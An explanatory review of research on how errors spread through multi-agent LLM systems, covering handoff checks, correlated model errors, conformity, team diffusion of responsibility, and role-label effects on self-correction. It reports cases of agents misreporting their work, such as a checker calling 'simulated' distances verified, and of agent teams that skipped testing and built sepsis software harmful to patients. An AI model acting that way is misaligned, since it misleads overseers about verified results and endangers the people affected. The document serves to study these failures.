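Singh and Pawar built this pipeline and ran it on 140 questions about company filings. After the research stage, they altered 346 numbers, shifting amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. GPT-4o, auditing each agent's text without access to the sources, flagged 72% of the errors in the researcher's text, 60% in the analyst's, 53% in the writer's and 51% in the reviewer's.

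Another experiment compared a pipeline without checks, one with a check after the last agent, and one with a check at every handoff.

| | No checks | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that when a check happens matters more than whether it happens. The comparison cannot show this, because the final check could flag errors but no later agent could correct them. The drop from 60.7% to 58.4% is probably due to chance. A fairer test would have sent the flagged report back to the writer.

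The checks at handoffs also relied on reference values that most systems lack. They compared every number with these values and passed the corrections to the next agent. A developer who already had the correct values could give them directly to the writer. Even with the corrections, the next agent removed the wrong number without adding the right one in 87 of 266 interventions, which left a gap in the report and probably explains the lower quality rating.

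In Singh and Pawar's study, the last check caught roughly 43% of the errors still in the text. Calculated the same way, the first check caught 78% and the second 74%, so errors were harder to catch once they were in prose, but many still were caught. Singh and Pawar infer that an error in prose is almost impossible to recover, because they report that 89.3% of errors escape the last check. That percentage appears to count all 346 errors, although only about a quarter were still in the text by then.

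The auditor's results need a similar correction, because an auditor cannot flag an error that has disappeared. Without checks, about a third of the errors were gone by the time the writer had finished. The fall in detection between the first two stages is better evidence that errors become harder to spot. About 92% of the errors were still in the analyst's text, but the auditor's detection rate had dropped by 12 points. The two experiments used different models, so this comparison is approximate, but it suggests that turning a figure into a calculation hides some errors.

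### Repeating an error and reporting one

Counting wrong values in later agents' texts can also exaggerate how far errors spread. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) corrects his own earlier study for this mistake. Three agents planned a trip together, and one agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In one analysis, sharing every agent's messages with the others raised the average error score from 0.289 to 0.554, which looked as if the error had spread. But the judge model had counted any mention of a wrong value as an error, so a planner that wrote "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" got an error for mentioning Lisbon.

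Rodrigues had three other models separate values that an agent asserted from values it attributed to someone else. With that separation, the effect of sharing messages fell to −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Teammates who had seen the wrong destination attributed it to another agent in 49 of 50 texts and gave the correct destination in the other. No human has checked the models' labels yet, and some later trials showed a slight increase in asserted errors.

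The agents' prompt had told them to point out discrepancies, and they were able to do so. Gong's receivers mostly had to return a single answer, so they had to choose between conflicting claims. A treatment agent may do better if it can reply that the triage message lists pneumonia but the BNP result suggests heart failure.

### False alarms at the handoff

*Maat* (Elina, 2026), a paper from a company developing software that checks handoffs, provides some evidence on what happens when the checks are imperfect. It tested fixed rules that use no language model, such as one that rejects a 40% discount when the contract allows 10%. The software stopped the workflow when a handoff broke a rule. The paper's first version reported improvements in all six simulated workflows, but a later audit found that some of the scoring had counted any early stop as a caught error, even when there was no error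 to catch.

A manual review of all 94 stops found that 35 were false alarms caused by faults in the checking software. If those count as failures, the workflows with checks scored lower than those without in four of six cases. The simulated hospital triage was the worst affected, as 16 of its 22 stops could not be attributed to a real defect. When Elina excluded the runs stopped by false alarms, scores rose by 8–29% in five workflows and hardly changed in the sixth. Excluding these runs favours the software, because a hospital could not exclude patients whose treatment was stopped by mistake.

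### Where failed runs go wrong

These experiments isolate one kind of failure, so they don't show what share of all failures it causes. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. About 44% were system design problems, such as agents disobeying the task or not knowing when to stop. Another 32% were problems between agents, and 24% were missing or faulty checks of the work.

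This scheme covers both kinds of error about inherited conclusions. An agent that approves a colleague's mistake has made an "incorrect verification", and one that disregards a correct message has "ignored other agent's input". *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found the second kind in teams whose agents work for different people and keep private information, where one agent delegates a task and then does not use the result.

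A failure labelled "incorrect verification" may have started with a much earlier error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues had Claude trace 95 failed runs back to their earliest mistake. The typical error entered about a fifth of the way through the run, and agents reused it at a median of five points before its effect became visible. In the larger of the two collections they used, the median distance between the error and its visible effect was 5.5 steps, and the longest was 126. Among the 44 runs with an incorrect verification, the earliest mistake was a wrong decision in 16, something an agent made up in 16, and a corrupted handoff in 6. In several runs, a manager agent passed on a garbled version of the task, so the team answered the wrong question.

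In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. No agent acted on it in 60 of those runs. In 41 of the 60, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that some gym distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Gong's receivers failed in a similar way when they quoted the right passage but gave the wrong answer.

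The sample includes only failed runs, so 60 out of 68 is not the rate at which agents ignore contrary evidence. Runs in which an agent used such evidence in time presumably tended to succeed. Claude also knew that each run had failed, which may have made the warning signs easier to see, and no human or other model checked its reading. In 59% of the runs where a human had already labeled the original error, Claude's choice was within one step of that label. In most of the other labeled runs, Claude chose an earlier step than the human did, as one would expect from a search for the first mistake.

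### Learning which agent to trust

A receiver that repeatedly works with the same upstream agents could learn which of them are reliable. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this with Claude models. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

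Newer models were better at this. As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5's stayed around 85%. The scouts' lies were scripted and concerned facts that another scout could contradict. A triage agent's misreading of a chart would be harder to catch if the treatment agent misread it the same way.

Anthropic warns against simply making agents more sceptical. In a second test, groups of four agents had to make a choice. The information they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only individual members had the facts needed to identify the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. More scepticism would help an agent with a lying scout, but in this test it could lead the group to dismiss the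 one member whose information mattered.

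## Is agreement among several agents stronger evidence?

Suppose ten agents read the woman's chart and all answer "pneumonia". The more independent their errors are, the stronger the evidence from their agreement. If they tend to make the same mistakes, ten answers are worth little more than one. When agents copy each other, their errors are no longer independent, as in the cascades of identical diagnoses described earlier. Agents that never see each other's answers can also make the same mistakes, because they learned from similar data or because the chart itself is misleading.

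### The effective number of opinions

The correlation r between two agents' errors measures how far they overlap. It is 0 if one agent's mistake gives no information about whether the other is wrong, and 1 if they are always wrong together. For n agents whose errors all correlate at r, the effective number of opinions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same cluster tend to give similar answers. If n agents err independently, the share of them that is wrong has a variance of v/n, where v is the variance for one agent. A correlation of r between any two agents' errors multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the group is only as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent agents. For ten agents with r = 0.5, that is 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent agents.

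| Correlation of errors | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The effective number of independent agents never exceeds 1/r, however many agents a developer adds. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for language models used as judges.

The formula doesn't directly give the chance that a unanimous verdict is right. Suppose each of ten agents chooses correctly between two equally likely diagnoses 70% of the time. In half of all cases, something in the chart leads them all to the same answer, and in the other half they answer independently. Their errors then correlate at 0.5. When they are unanimous, they are right about 71% of the time, barely more often than a single agent, because nearly all unanimous verdicts come from the charts that lead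 them to the same answer. Two independent agents who agreed would be right 84% of the time. In this example, the majority in an eight-to-two split would be right 99% of the time, because the agents split only when they answer independently.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

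Even independent models would share more errors than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Among 38 models on ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more errors than expected. Pairs whose writing had little structure in common, measured by how well a compression program could shrink their texts together, had about half as much excess overlap as the most similar pairs. A developer could therefore choose models that share fewer errors, though even the least similar pairs shared some. For someone relying on the agreement, the figures that don't correct for tempting answers matter more, because a shared wrong answer is misleading regardless of why the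 models chose it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

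Unanimity was still useful evidence, since a typical model in the panel was right only about 68% of the time. But the majority vote scored 72.0%, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%, and on two similar datasets it was 6.5 and 2.5 points behind the best model. People disagree about many of the items, so the "correct" answer was sometimes debatable, but a separate test with fixed correct answers gave almost the same number of effective opinions, 2.0.

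A vote can also discard a correct minority answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of the lone correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

Forecasts overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. At that correlation, three models provide as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Surprising events explain some of the models' correlation because they make everyone's forecasts wrong at once, but they also raise the correlation among people.

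The formula is misleading if r measures agreement instead of shared error. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) concludes that five models were equivalent to 1.6 independent opinions, based on a correlation of 0.52 among their answers. That figure is probably too low, because the same method would count five perfect models as one opinion, since they would always agree.

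### Copies of one model and mixed teams

If one model makes the same mistakes repeatedly, a team of different models should provide stronger evidence than a team of copies. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested this with teams of up to 30 agents. The agents answered separately, then revised their answers twice after seeing each other's. Some teams were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, and others were equal mixes of three small models from different companies. The table gives the estimated ceiling on the effective number of agents after discussion.

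| Questions | Copies of one model | Three different models |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult academic subjects (MMLU-Hard) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Maths problems (GSM-Hard) | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Mixing models helped, but even 30 agents from three families were equivalent to fewer than three independent agents. These figures measure the variety of answers rather than errors, so a team scores lower when its agents agree on the right answer.

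On the maths problems, the copies' accuracy rose by 16.4 points when they saw each other's answers and by 18.2 points when each only reconsidered its own, so the improvement apparently came from making a second attempt rather than from discussion.

Using models from different companies also doesn't guarantee different errors. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. A developer who wants independent opinions has to measure how much the models' errors overlap on the specific task.

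### Agents that see earlier choices

In these measurements of shared error, the models mostly answered alone. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested what happens when agents can see a running count of earlier choices. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded songs by unknown bands. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 separate populations:

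- One population of 1,440 agents saw no counts.
- Eight populations of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song already had.
- Eight populations of 720 agents saw the counts and a list of songs ranked by them.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the counts moved each population's recommendations away from those of agents that saw no counts. The average shift was about nine times as large as the human shift in Music Lab with counts alone, and about four times as large with the ranked list. The ratio fell because ranking increased the human shift much more than the models' shift, which still grew by about 65%.

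With counts alone, models without reasoning moved 2.4 times as far as reasoning models did. With the ranked list, they moved 3.2 times as far, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. Early choices also had a lasting effect. For all 13 models, with the ranked list, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. In 15 of the 16 human populations, choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in the second half of the experiment, but the models' choices did not do so consistently.

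Choosing between songs has no correct answer, so the study can't show that these groups made worse decisions. It may also be sensible for an agent that can read only four songs to choose them using other agents' recommendations. The comparison with humans is also inexact, because the agents read lyrics, whereas Music Lab's participants listened to music and could try as many songs as they liked.

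### Conformity on factual questions

Researchers can test whether following the group does harm by using questions with correct answers. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone, then again after reading answers attributed to other models. The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer for the wrong one their peers favoured. MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, while SimpleQA asks factual questions without answer options.

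| What the peers said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most gave a wrong answer, one gave the correct one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

One correct dissenter thus protected some answers. Models also gave in to wrong peers less often on subjects they knew well. Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, and a model has little basis for keeping a guess. But even among answers that models had kept when one wrong peer disagreed, four wrong peers reversed 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

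Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often models accepted a correct answer from their peers. Prompts that helped models keep their own correct answers made them less likely to accept correct ones from peers. On MMLU, the strongest prompt from earlier research increased how often models kept correct answers by 7.9 percentage points but reduced how often they accepted valid corrections by 15.3 points. Asking models to work through the question before answering improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points respectively, on MMLU subjects where the models could usually work out the answer themselves. On GPQA and SimpleQA, however, it had the same trade-off as the other prompts.

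Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, explains why this trade-off is hard to avoid. Changing an answer does harm exactly when the original answer was right, so blocking only harmful changes requires knowing whether it was right. Models' confidence and internal signals indicate this only roughly. Across six model families, the best signals had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) concludes that agreement on a wrong answer does more harm than agreement on the right answer does good. The study showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers. When all six peers were wrong, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, compared with 15.6% when the peers were divided. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7% when the peers were divided.

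That comparison exaggerates the difference. In the divided group, three peers gave the correct answer and the others each gave a different wrong one. The correct answer therefore already had the most support, so making the peers unanimously correct changed the group less than making them unanimously wrong. The questions that a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, mostly copied a unanimous group whether it was right or wrong, abandoning 95.5% of its correct answers and fixing 98.2% of its wrong ones.

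Newer models also conform, at least when the group's answer is plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, gave six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, sentences with a missing word. They asked each question 100 times without peers and 100 times with a stated consensus. When ten invented participants all chose a word that the model sometimes used anyway, the model picked it 49 percentage points more often on average. When the model had never used the word, the increase was 30 points if its meaning was close to that of the model's favourite, and zero if it was far off. Several words can fit a blank, so much of this conformity is harmless. But a plausible answer can also be wrong. If several agents all diagnosed pneumonia in a breathless patient who actually had heart failure, another agent could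 easily accept the diagnosis.

Increasing the group from five participants to ten changed the average effect by less than three points. This could mean that models treat additional matching answers as partly redundant, but these experiments did not compare peers who had answered independently with peers who had copied. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) found that the number of peers mattered a great deal in a different setting. A small Mistral model almost never shared a political post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but when 20 of 100 had, it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Its instructions were to maximise engagement, so following a crowd was arguably part of its task.

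Hu also let groups of small models revise their answers repeatedly. On questions about common misconceptions, groups that began mostly correct ended with a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run. Groups that began mostly wrong did so 0% to 32% of the time, and increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 did not help. A vote before the discussion would usually have been wrong in those groups too, so the discussion did not necessarily lower accuracy, but it removed the disagreement that could have warned an outside reader.

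### Why agents in teams check less

A team's result can also appear to have several agents' approval when none of them has checked all of it. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026), Claude models built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose a compromise. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not message each other.

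With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about 5 points for Opus 4.1 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another Claude model read and label the transcripts. According to its labels, Mythos teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data and less likely to discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents' software caught 24.1 points more cases than the teams', but only 3.9 points more once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours.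 This is a statistical association, since the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. The labelling model also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations.

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows how many more sepsis cases the changed teams' software caught than an ordinary team's, averaged over the models.

| Change | Improvement in percentage points |
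|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 |
| Written safety requirements | 15.2 |
| One agent responsible for safety | 26.4 |
| Written requirements and a responsible agent | 31.8 |

The improvement from group chat was not statistically significant. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one coding agent responsible for the finished system and letting it change any file worked best. Teams given the written requirements did not test more, so the requirements probably worked by making each agent's own decisions more cautious.

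The safer software caught more cases, but it also led to more patients being treated, at higher cost. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the gap between teams and single agents was only 3 to 17 points. Combining the two changes was again the most reliable remedy, but Opus 4.7 was the only model for which less testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap. All the agents were Claude models, so teams of other models may behave differently.

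## Does it matter whose conclusion it appears to be?

Every message in a model's context has a role label, such as user, assistant or tool. To test whether the label affects how a model treats a mistake, researchers put the same wrong statement in the model's own reply, a user's message or a tool's output, and compare how often the model corrects it. If the model corrects the statement in one place but not another, lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because the model can evidently recognise the error.

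### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) makes this comparison on 14 open models without reasoning mode. In one condition, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1, and the model must continue a reply that already begins with "The answer is 3". In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. The test has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school maths problems with a planted mistake, and 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that language models had made.

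A model's accuracy is the share of problems where it still reaches the correct answer. Tsui then calculates a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

For example, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 97.4% of the school maths problems when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own reply. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.67, so the blind spot is 33%. The average blind spot for the 14 open models was 64.5%.

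Tsui could not write the start of most commercial models' replies, but could do so for two Claude models. The two models' average blind spots were smaller, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Model and problems | Correct, error in user's message | Correct, error in own reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, trivial | 82.2% | 69.2% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, school maths | 88.4% | 32.8% | 63% |
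| Claude 3.5 Haiku, harder maths | 38.2% | 8.0% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, trivial | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, school maths | 97.4% | 65.5% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, harder maths | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34% |

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when it affects few errors. Haiku's 79% on the harder problems is a drop of 30 percentage points, while Sonnet's 57% on the trivial ones is a drop of 57 points.

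Oddly, Sonnet did worst on the easiest questions. This is probably because "The answer is 3" is already a complete reply, so the model can stop there, as it does in Tsui's printed example, whereas a user's message always calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the role of a text from its position in the conversation. The treatment agent's situation differs from both of these, because its first answer is a finished turn followed by a new message.

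### "Wait", and models that reason

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the school maths problems, the open models' average accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they reached when the error was in the user's message. "But" and "However" raised accuracy to about 60%. All three words stop the model from ending its reply and also suggest that something is wrong, so the test doesn't show which effect matters more. It also doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, because every problem came with a planted error.

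Tsui traces the blind spot to training. In five common collections of training examples for ordinary models, the typical example contains no words like "wait" or "however". In two large collections of reasoning examples, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of the reasoning examples, and the model's accuracy on school maths with errors in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy with errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. That fall also shrank the blind spot, but most of the shrinkage came from the model's improvement on errors in its own reply.

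Reasoning models had a small blind spot or even a negative one, meaning that they corrected errors more often when the errors appeared to be their own than when they appeared to be the user's. Qwen3-32B makes a good comparison because it can run with reasoning on or off. Averaged over the three sets of problems, it corrected errors in its own reply 4.5% of the time with reasoning off, 79.3% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning on.

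Errors that models make on their own are harder to fix this way. Tsui collected mistakes that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and some of those corrections may have come from having another attempt. The 64.5% figure therefore applies to planted errors, many of which the model would never have made. If the treatment agent has misread a blood result, it may well misread it again when a user presents the agent's conclusion.

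### Moving a claim out of the model's thoughts

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested more kinds of label. They planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's written thoughts and then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the other conditions, they first added an identical copy of the claim as a user's message, as a calculator's result, or as a "memory" in a system message, which developers normally use for instructions. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly said the claim was wrong. The table gives the correction rates for arithmetic, with 30 problems per model.

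| Model | Only in its thoughts | Copy from user | Copy from calculator | Copy in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

At least one outside label significantly increased error correction in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject. The exceptions were gpt-oss-20B and one set of logic puzzles, where models already corrected most errors without a label. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, identified the error every time in a small extra test, wherever the error appeared. But reasoning mode was not always enough. With it on, Qwen3-30B still went from 53.3% to 83.3% when the claim also appeared as a memory. The newest models in either study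 date from 2025, and the results for reasoning models suggest that the gap could be smaller in current models.

The labels affected how often models pointed out the error much more than how often they answered correctly. Qwen2.5-72B gave the correct final answer 76.7% of the time when the error appeared only in its thoughts, and 80.0% when the claim also appeared as a memory. For Llama the figures were 70.0% and 56.7%, and neither difference was significant. The models had mostly been working around the mistake without mentioning it. That is fine for an arithmetic problem, but an agent that silently works around a wrong diagnosis leaves it in the record for the next agent to read.

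Chen and colleagues kept only problems where the model had already failed to point out the error in its own thoughts, which makes the gap larger than it would be on a random set. They also relabelled only wrong claims, so the rates don't show whether a label that leads a model to reject more wrong claims also leads it to reject more correct ones. They propose measuring this next.

### Is it authorship, position or format?

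In both experiments with planted errors, the researchers wrote or chose the error in every condition, so neither experiment varies who really wrote the text. The conditions differ in who appears to have written it, and in its position and format. Tsui therefore describes the result as an effect of conversational role, not authorship.

Some evidence suggests that the role matters apart from the wording. Tsui measured how a model's internal activity differed, on average, between errors in its own reply and errors in a user's message, then shifted the activity towards the "user" side as the model read its own reply. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school maths rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. At a stronger setting, the model sometimes started a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if it were answering somebody else. However, the measured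 difference could reflect the text's position as well as its role, since both changed together. "Wait" barely moved the model's activity in this direction, so it seems to work in another way.

Chen and colleagues' additional tests on Qwen2.5-72B suggest that format does a lot of the work:

| How the second copy of the claim appeared | Explicitly corrected |
|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% |
| In the model's thoughts again | 23.3% |
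| In plain brackets, with no role | 33.3% |
| In a system message, with a made-up word as its tag | 30.0% |
| In a system message tagged "note" | 50.0% |
| In a system message tagged "memory" | 70.0% |

Repeating the claim in the model's thoughts made no significant difference, so repetition alone doesn't explain the effect. But a system message with a meaningless tag did no better than brackets with no role. This fits poorly with the paper's main conclusion, that the role label is responsible, because the tag's meaning seems to have mattered more than the role. It fits better with the paper's idea of "addressability", that a model can check its thoughts but has trouble singling out one statement in them to reject. A tag such as "memory" would let it write that the memory is wrong. General warnings that the model's earlier thoughts might contain errors helped little, with correction rates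 between 0% and 23.3%.

A cleaner test of authorship would put the same answer in a user's message each time, and tell the model in one condition that it wrote the answer and in the other that another model did. The answer's position and format would then stay the same.

### Why did labels make no difference between agents?

These results seem to conflict with those of Gong and colleagues, who found no detectable difference between attributing a wrong message to a teammate, to an unverified tool or to nobody. For two of their three receivers, an equivalence test on the HotpotQA questions limited any difference to within five percentage points. The third receiver, Kimi K2.6, made too few errors for a firm conclusion.

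The findings may be compatible, but this is an interpretation that no experiment here tests directly. Gong's labels all describe an outside source, so they never compare the model's own words with someone else's. A model could treat its own replies differently from everything else while paying little attention to which outside source a claim comes from. Llama's results count against a simple version of this idea, because the model corrected 3.3% of claims when a copy was attributed to the calculator and 86.7% when one was attributed to memory. But the two studies also differ in method, since Chen and colleagues changed the message's actual role and format, while Gong's team changed its description.

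The studies also measured different outcomes. Gong's team scored final answers, and Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of the label on those either. Tsui did find an effect on final answers, but in a test where the model could stop after the wrong answer.

The type of error probably matters too. A model can immediately reject "5 × 16 = 96". The messages in Gong's study contained mistakes that another model had made naturally, with arguments supporting them, and receivers often followed the messages even after quoting the right evidence. Tsui suggests that passing one agent's output to another may help because it turns an internal error into an external one. Gong's results suggest that this works only if the receiver can see what is wrong.

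Who actually wrote a conclusion may also matter, even when nothing labels its author. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, receivers were more likely to repeat the stance they were given when the same model had produced it. This could happen without the receivers recognising their own writing, because two copies of a model are likely to find the same arguments convincing.

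### Authority to instruct and reliability as a source

Developers' published rules deal mainly with whose instructions a model should follow, rather than whose conclusions it should rely on. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the chain of command as "a framework for deciding which instructions should apply in a given situation". OpenAI's ranking of sources has changed. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, thezvi's commentary on the first version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and then tool. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also by thezvi, gives a later order that ends in untrusted text.

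A source's rank in such an order is separate from its reliability, as the table shows for the emergency department.

| Source | Can it instruct the treatment agent? | How far should the agent believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's developer | Yes | Reliable about hospital policy, but knows nothing about this patient |
| A patient using the system | Yes, within the developer's limits | Usually reliable about symptoms, less so about the diagnosis |
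| The laboratory system | No | Usually very reliable about test results |
| The triage agent | Only if it is delegating the task | Depends on its track record and the evidence it had |

The triage agent instructs the treatment agent to recommend treatment and claims that the patient has pneumonia. Anthropic's constitution gives a delegating agent the standing of a developer or user, so the treatment agent should normally follow the instruction, but it can still doubt the diagnosis.

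Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude can trust a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty". Claude can also be suspicious of another agent that is clearly adversarial or ill-intentioned, but this is little help when a triage agent is honest but mistaken. Anthropic expects to publish more detailed guidance on systems with several models. It also warns Claude not to "blindly trust or defer to Anthropic on all things", although Anthropic has more authority than any other source.

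Chen and colleagues' results offer some evidence that models don't simply confuse authority with reliability. System messages usually have more authority than users' messages, so a model that made this mistake should find a claim in system memory especially hard to reject. In seven of the 12 combinations, models rejected the claim most often when it was in system memory. However, the models could check these claims for themselves, which they couldn't do with a diagnosis based on an unrecorded examination.

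But a source with authority can tell a model what to believe. Anthropic allows a developer to have Claude trust users' statements about their occupation, for example. Chen and colleagues tested an extreme version with arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had already solved correctly. When they planted a wrong claim in memory, the model adopted it 3.3% of the time, the same rate as with no planted claim. When they added an instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the rate rose to 70%. A developer who tells the treatment agent that diagnoses in the chart are already confirmed could therefore stop the agent from making checks it would otherwise have made.

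## Should a wrong conclusion be deleted from the history or corrected in it?

If a model's own earlier errors make new ones more likely, deleting the earlier errors from its context should help, as dropping old turns did in the running-sum task. But many agents also change things outside their context. Suppose the treatment agent concludes "pneumonia" and orders amoxicillin through the hospital's system. It then sees the raised BNP and decides heart failure is more likely. Deleting the diagnosis and the order from its history would leave the order active in the hospital's system and remove the agent's main reason to cancel it.

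### A wrong entry in a weekly plan

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when their history conflicts with the facts. In its first experiment, agents fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up options with tools and storing one in each slot. The researchers took 319 runs in which an agent had stored a wrong value and saved the grid and the history two-thirds of the way through each run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each saved point for up to 24 steps.

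The stored plan was the same across four versions of the history. In the invented example below, Thursday's dinner should be soup, but the agent has stored curry. Recovery is the share of the next few slots needing work (usually three) that hold the right value at the end.

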